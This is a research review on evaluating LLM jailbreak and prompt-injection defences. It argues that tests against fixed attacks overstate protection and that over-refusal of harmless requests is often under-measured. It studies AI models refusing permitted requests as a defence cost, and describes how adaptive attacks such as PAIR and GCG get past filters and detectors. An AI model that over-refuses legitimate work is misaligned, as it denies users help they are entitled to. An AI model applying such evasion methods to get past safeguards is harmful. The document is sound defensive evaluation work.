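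Papers that test a defense only against fixed attacks may overstate its benefit. A stronger attack can reduce that benefit, while the cost to ordinary users stays the same.

The estimated rate of over-refusal depends on which harmless requests the developer chooses. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector that refused 0.74% of ordinary reasoning, maths and coding prompts but 15.56% of the alarming-looking prompts in XSTest. The undefended model refused 12.22% of the XSTest prompts. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports consistently higher over-refusal on XSTest than on ordinary prompts across several defences. A developer can sample harmless requests from real traffic, but cannot sample attacks that people will invent after the defence is released.

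### How two defences can change places

In this invented example, an attacker who adapts can still use the old attacks as well as new ones, so adapting never lowers the attacker's success rate.

| | Harmless requests refused | Success of fixed attacks | Success after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2% | 60% | 60% |
| Defence A | 4% | 5% | 55% |
| Defence B | 6% | 15% | 22% |

Against fixed attacks, A beats B on both measures, so B is not on the Pareto frontier. A seems to stop 55 of every 100 attacks while adding two refusals per 100 harmless requests. Once attackers adapt, A stops only five of every 100 attacks and B stops 38. A developer who chose A would get almost no protection, and the model would still refuse twice as many harmless requests as before.

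A defence can fail like this if it detects a side effect of the known attacks. GCG, a common jailbreak method, adds a string of near-gibberish to a request, and a perplexity filter blocks text that looks unnatural. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a filter cut GCG's success rate against the model Vicuna-13B from 80% to 3%. PAIR, which has a second language model rewrite the request in ordinary sentences, succeeded 69% of the time with or without the filter.

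### The record of re-examined defences

Many defences for image classifiers have failed this way. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. They found that seven relied on gradient masking, and broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the two that didn't was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which lowers clean accuracy.

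*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined 13 more defences and broke all of them. The researchers read each defence's paper and code to work out why it might fail, then built an attack around that weakness. The defences' developers had already attempted adaptive tests, so a paper that reports such a test may still have missed an attack that breaks its defence.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes the same problem in Sabre, a defence whose paper included no adaptive attack. Sabre's reported accuracy was higher under a 100-step attack than under a single-step one, a warning sign that the longer attack was not working properly. The Sabre paper also reported a robust accuracy of 30% for adversarial training, the method it compared Sabre with, when the correct figure was over 90%. A comparison can therefore favour a new defence both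 by testing it too weakly and by understating the old one's robustness.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported attack success rates above 90% against most of 12 published defences for language models. Most of the 12 were originally reported to have rates near zero.

### Combining filters without adapting the attacks

Some recent papers report several kinds of drawback alongside their security results. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defences, alone and in combination. Some defences filter the request, some change it before the model reads it, and others filter the answer. Luo and Han allowed 5 to 80 tries per harmful goal, depending on the type of attack, and counted a goal as reached if any try succeeded.

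The table gives results for three recommended combinations on GPT-5.4-mini. The fall in attack success is relative, so a 90% fall would cut a success rate from 50% to 5%. Answer quality is the relative change in how often a judge model preferred GPT-5.4-mini's answers over those of a reference model. Without a defence, GPT-5.4-mini refused none of XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Combination | Fall in attack success | Change in answer quality | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
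|---|---|---|---|
| Request filters, a safety reminder and answer filters | 100% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Request filters and answer filters | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Two request filters only | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |

The combination that refused the fewest XSTest prompts lowered answer quality the most. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it again refused only 1.2% of prompts but lowered quality by 10.1%. A developer who looked only at XSTest would miss this loss of quality. Luo and Han attribute the higher refusal rates to extreme cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card, and describe the overall loss of utility as minimal. That assessment is reasonable for a general chatbot, but a rise in refusals of harmless prompts from zero to about 8% could matter more to a crime novelist.

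The attackers in the security tests barely adapted. Luo and Han chose five attacks that worked well on undefended models, then ran them against the defences with the same number of tries. The attack called "Adaptive" uses the same published template and suffix against every defence. Another uses a language model to write new versions of each request, but nobody redesigned it to get past these filters. The falls of 90% to 100% in attack success show that the combinations stop known attacks, even with many repeated tries, but not how well they would work against an attacker who targets the filters.

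Luo and Han acknowledge this. They argue that choosing attacks to suit particular defences could look like cherry-picking and that testing every attack against every defence would take too many resources.

### A defence that attackers could probe

Lin and colleagues went further and let two attacks adapt. Their defence assumes that successful jailbreaks are fragile, because an attacker has usually revised a refused request many times to find a version that works. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding. The defence changes one number in each of a few embeddings and checks whether the model now refuses. It tries various changes up to a set limit and classifies the prompt as a jailbreak if any of them causes a refusal.

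The defence had little effect on ordinary instructions. It wrongly flagged at most 2% of prompts in two standard test sets, and the share of instructions that Vicuna-13B followed correctly stayed at 47.0%. SmoothLLM, an older defence that alters random characters in the prompt, reduced that share to 24.0%.

PAIR and another attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, were run both as fixed attacks and as adaptive ones, which targeted each defended model directly and could respond to its refusals. PAIR's success rate against the new defence never exceeded 4%. The next table shows how the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, the stronger attack, changed when it could adapt. Among the defences, Erase-and-Check tests versions of a prompt with parts removed, and RESTA adds noise to the embeddings.

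| Defence | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 31% | 60% |
| Erase-and-Check | 37% → 50% | 14% → 23% | 34% → 41% |
| RESTA | 44% → 48% | 20% → 25% | 49% → 46% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% → 52% | 24% → 28% | 53% → 49% |
| New defence | 26% → 33% | 10% → 17% | 29% → 30% |

The new defence did best in every column, before and after the attack adapted. But on Llama-2, its jailbreak rate rose from 10% to 17% under the adaptive attack, a 70% increase that the fixed test had missed. On Vicuna, Erase-and-Check and RESTA swapped ranks, as in the invented example, though a two-point difference after adaptation could easily be chance.

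On Qwen, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one against both RESTA and SmoothLLM. A real attacker could keep using the fixed attack, so the success rates should be at least 49% against RESTA and 53% against SmoothLLM. Either the results vary by several points between runs or the adaptation didn't always help, so a small rise in success rate under an "adaptive attack" is weak evidence that a defence is strong.

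The adaptation was also limited. Lin and colleagues didn't adapt GCG or the other two attacks in their fixed tests. They report no attack that searches for jailbreaks that keep working when the embeddings change, which would be the obvious way to attack a defence that relies on jailbreaks being fragile.

The results also leave out two possible drawbacks. The false-alarm tests used ordinary instructions but no borderline ones, such as a question about killing a Python process. A defence that searches for a way to make the model refuse seems especially likely to flag these. Harmless prompts also need the most computation, because the search can stop early on a jailbreak but has to use all its tries before it can classify a prompt as harmless. With a limit of 50 tries, which was enough to catch about 90% of jailbreaks, nearly every ordinary user would wait for 50 checks unless the developer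 ran them in parallel.

### Defences against hidden instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for somebody else. *PIArena* (2026) tested defences against both fixed attacks and attacks that adapt to the defence. An adaptive attack succeeded 99% of the time with no defence, and it got past almost all of the defences tested. SecAlign++, a more aggressive defence, gave real protection by holding the attack to 21%, but it sharply lowered average performance on ordinary tasks, from 74% to 58%, even when nobody was attacking. PromptArmor kept ordinary performance at 74%, but a simple fixed attack succeeded against it 56% of the time.

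Another approach leaves the model unchanged and limits the actions it can take. Progent, for example, checks every action an AI agent tries to take, such as sending an email, against a set of rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues found in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote by hand to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

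A defence can still work when the attacker adapts. But 2.6% is again lower than the fixed attack's rate, so a better estimate of the risk is at least 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues used one small model and one attack template, and they call the result a single small-scale data point. Rules of this kind may also block some legitimate work. CaMeL, a related system, completed 77% of its tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

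### How common is the problem?

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on language-model defences lack adaptive tests, over-refusal measurements or both. The frequency can't be estimated from the defences that failed, because the 2018 and 2020 studies covered 22 image defences, while *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) found 1,652 papers that may concern defences against adversarial examples. Researchers also tend to re-examine defences they expect to learn something from, which may make failure look more common than it is.

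The closest count comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that a secret trigger later makes it misbehave. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, mostly from leading conferences, and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Only 39% of the defences at security conferences and 48% at AI conferences reported clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary inputs, even though it is easier to measure than robustness to an adaptive attacker. These figures may not carry over to jailbreaks.

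Other audits counted different faults. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security for nine problems and found at least one in every paper. The nine don't include missing adaptive tests or missing refusal rates. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) found that more than half of 30 security papers had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate. That category is broader than a missing adaptive test, and the papers predate today's chatbots.

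Several researchers say from experience that the problem is common. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) states that most evaluations use a fixed attack strategy and most published ones omit false-positive rates. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) identify defences whose developers largely ignored adaptive attacks. These statements are credible, but they don't give a figure for how often the problem occurs.

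### The case against demanding adaptive tests

One reasonable reply from developers of defences is that adaptive testing is expensive. Luo and Han used about 2,200 hours of GPU time even though they designed no attacks for particular defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) supports adaptive testing but predicts that few outsiders will re-examine language-model defences as they did image defences, because the models are expensive to run and current attacks are inefficient. If that is right, a defence may remain unbroken only because nobody has paid to attack it.

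Adaptive tests are also hard to standardize, because text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit. *Position* (2025) argues that for language models, neither the attacker's goal nor the set of permitted attacks is precisely defined. The result then depends partly on the attacker's skill, so two defences tested by different teams may not be comparable. Even for images, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a checklist of common faults but warns that passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation.

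A third reply is that adaptive tests give the attacker unrealistic access. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), for example, tests detectors against a white-box attacker, but customers of a commercial chatbot don't have white-box access. As with the image services that disguise their scores, a defence could fail that test and still stop most real attackers.

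This is a good objection to some adaptive tests, but an attacker can adapt without seeing inside the model. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo need only the model's answers. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest built to resemble a real email assistant, participants repeatedly revised their messages, and some got the assistant to send an email without triggering the detector. A developer who expects attackers to have only this kind of access can test with the same access and limit the claim to such attackers. The cost objection justifies a smaller test or a narrower claim, but a result against fixed attacks still isn't evidence about attackers who adapt.

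### What a fair comparison requires

Two defences should be set to refuse the same share of harmless requests before their security is compared, because moving a filter's threshold changes both how many harmless requests it refuses and how many attacks it blocks. Suppose that filter C, as supplied, refuses 2% of harmless requests and blocks 70% of attacks, while filter D refuses 8% and blocks 85%. If C's scores for harmless requests and for attacks follow bell curves of equal width, moving its threshold until it also refuses 8% of harmless requests would let it block 88% of attacks. C is then the better filter, and D blocks more attacks as supplied only because its threshold is stricter.

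According to *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), comparing the default thresholds of models that judge an agent's actions shows where developers set the thresholds, not how well the models tell attacks from legitimate actions. The paper recommends setting a limit on false alarms and choosing the threshold to meet it.

Lin and colleagues compare their defence with GuardReasoner, a separate filtering model, without matching the false-alarm rates. On Vicuna, GuardReasoner caught 76% of AutoDAN-Turbo's jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 38% of ordinary prompts from the AlpacaEval test set, while the new defence caught 65% and flagged 1%. The new defence is probably better, but measuring by how much would require a version of GuardReasoner with about 1% false alarms. The 38% is also hard to reconcile with Luo and Han's finding that screening answers with GuardReasoner lowered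 answer quality on AlpacaEval by only 8.3%. The same filter can therefore reduce usefulness by very different amounts in different set-ups.

The developer needs to measure attack success against each defence at many thresholds, because one defence may do better at a 1% refusal rate and another at 5%. Dang and colleagues plot jailbreak resistance against over-refusal with one point for each defence, so their plot compares the defences only at the settings tested. The attacker should also adapt again at each threshold, since the best attack on a lenient filter may fail against a strict one.

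Summarizing the frontier in a single number can hide its most important part. Researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input. Jia and colleagues point out that even a perfect AUC of 1 doesn't show whether the developer can find a good threshold in advance. Narisetty and colleagues cite their results for the detector Attention Tracker, which had an AUC of 1.00 on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on another test. After a simple adaptive change to the attacks, it missed all of them.

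An older defence needs the same careful tuning as the new one it is compared with. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five methods that aim to stop a model from revealing its training data. Their developers had presented them as more useful than DP-SGD, an established method that adds noise during training. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for high performance, which made its formal privacy guarantee meaningless, and none of the five could compete with it. The earlier tests had also underestimated the five methods' leakage by a factor of about ten.

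Each defence should also face an attacker with the same budget. When Luo and Han sent undisguised harmful requests to six undefended models, an average of 23% of the goals succeeded within five tries and 37% within 80. A defence tested with five tries could therefore look better than one tested with 80 simply because the attacker had fewer tries.

Researchers can't calculate an attack's success rate at one budget from its rate at another. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed over 99% of the time. Some targets must be much harder than others, so researchers have to run the longer test. The budget should also include the time people spend designing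 attacks, because a comparison of two defences isn't fair if experts spend a week attacking one and an afternoon attacking the other, even with equal queries.

Finally, both measures need uncertainty intervals. *ShallowDefend* (2026) gives 95% intervals for both, using 3,738 dialogues for safety but 250 XSTest prompts for over-refusal. A refusal rate of 8% has a margin of about 3.4 points with 250 prompts and 0.9 with a simple random sample of 3,738. In Luo and Han's results, the difference between 7.6% and 8.0% is one prompt. Researchers often measure over-refusal less precisely than safety, even though it is easier to measure.

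A confidence interval for attack success covers only chance variation in the attack the researcher ran. If an adaptive attack fails all 100 times, the 95% interval for its success rate still reaches nearly 4%, and a different attack could succeed every time. Selective publication adds error that no interval includes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that attack papers may favour successful attacks, while developers' reports may emphasize the defences they tested and omit attacks they never ran. It proposes that researchers register their attacks and defences before testing and keep results that show no effect.
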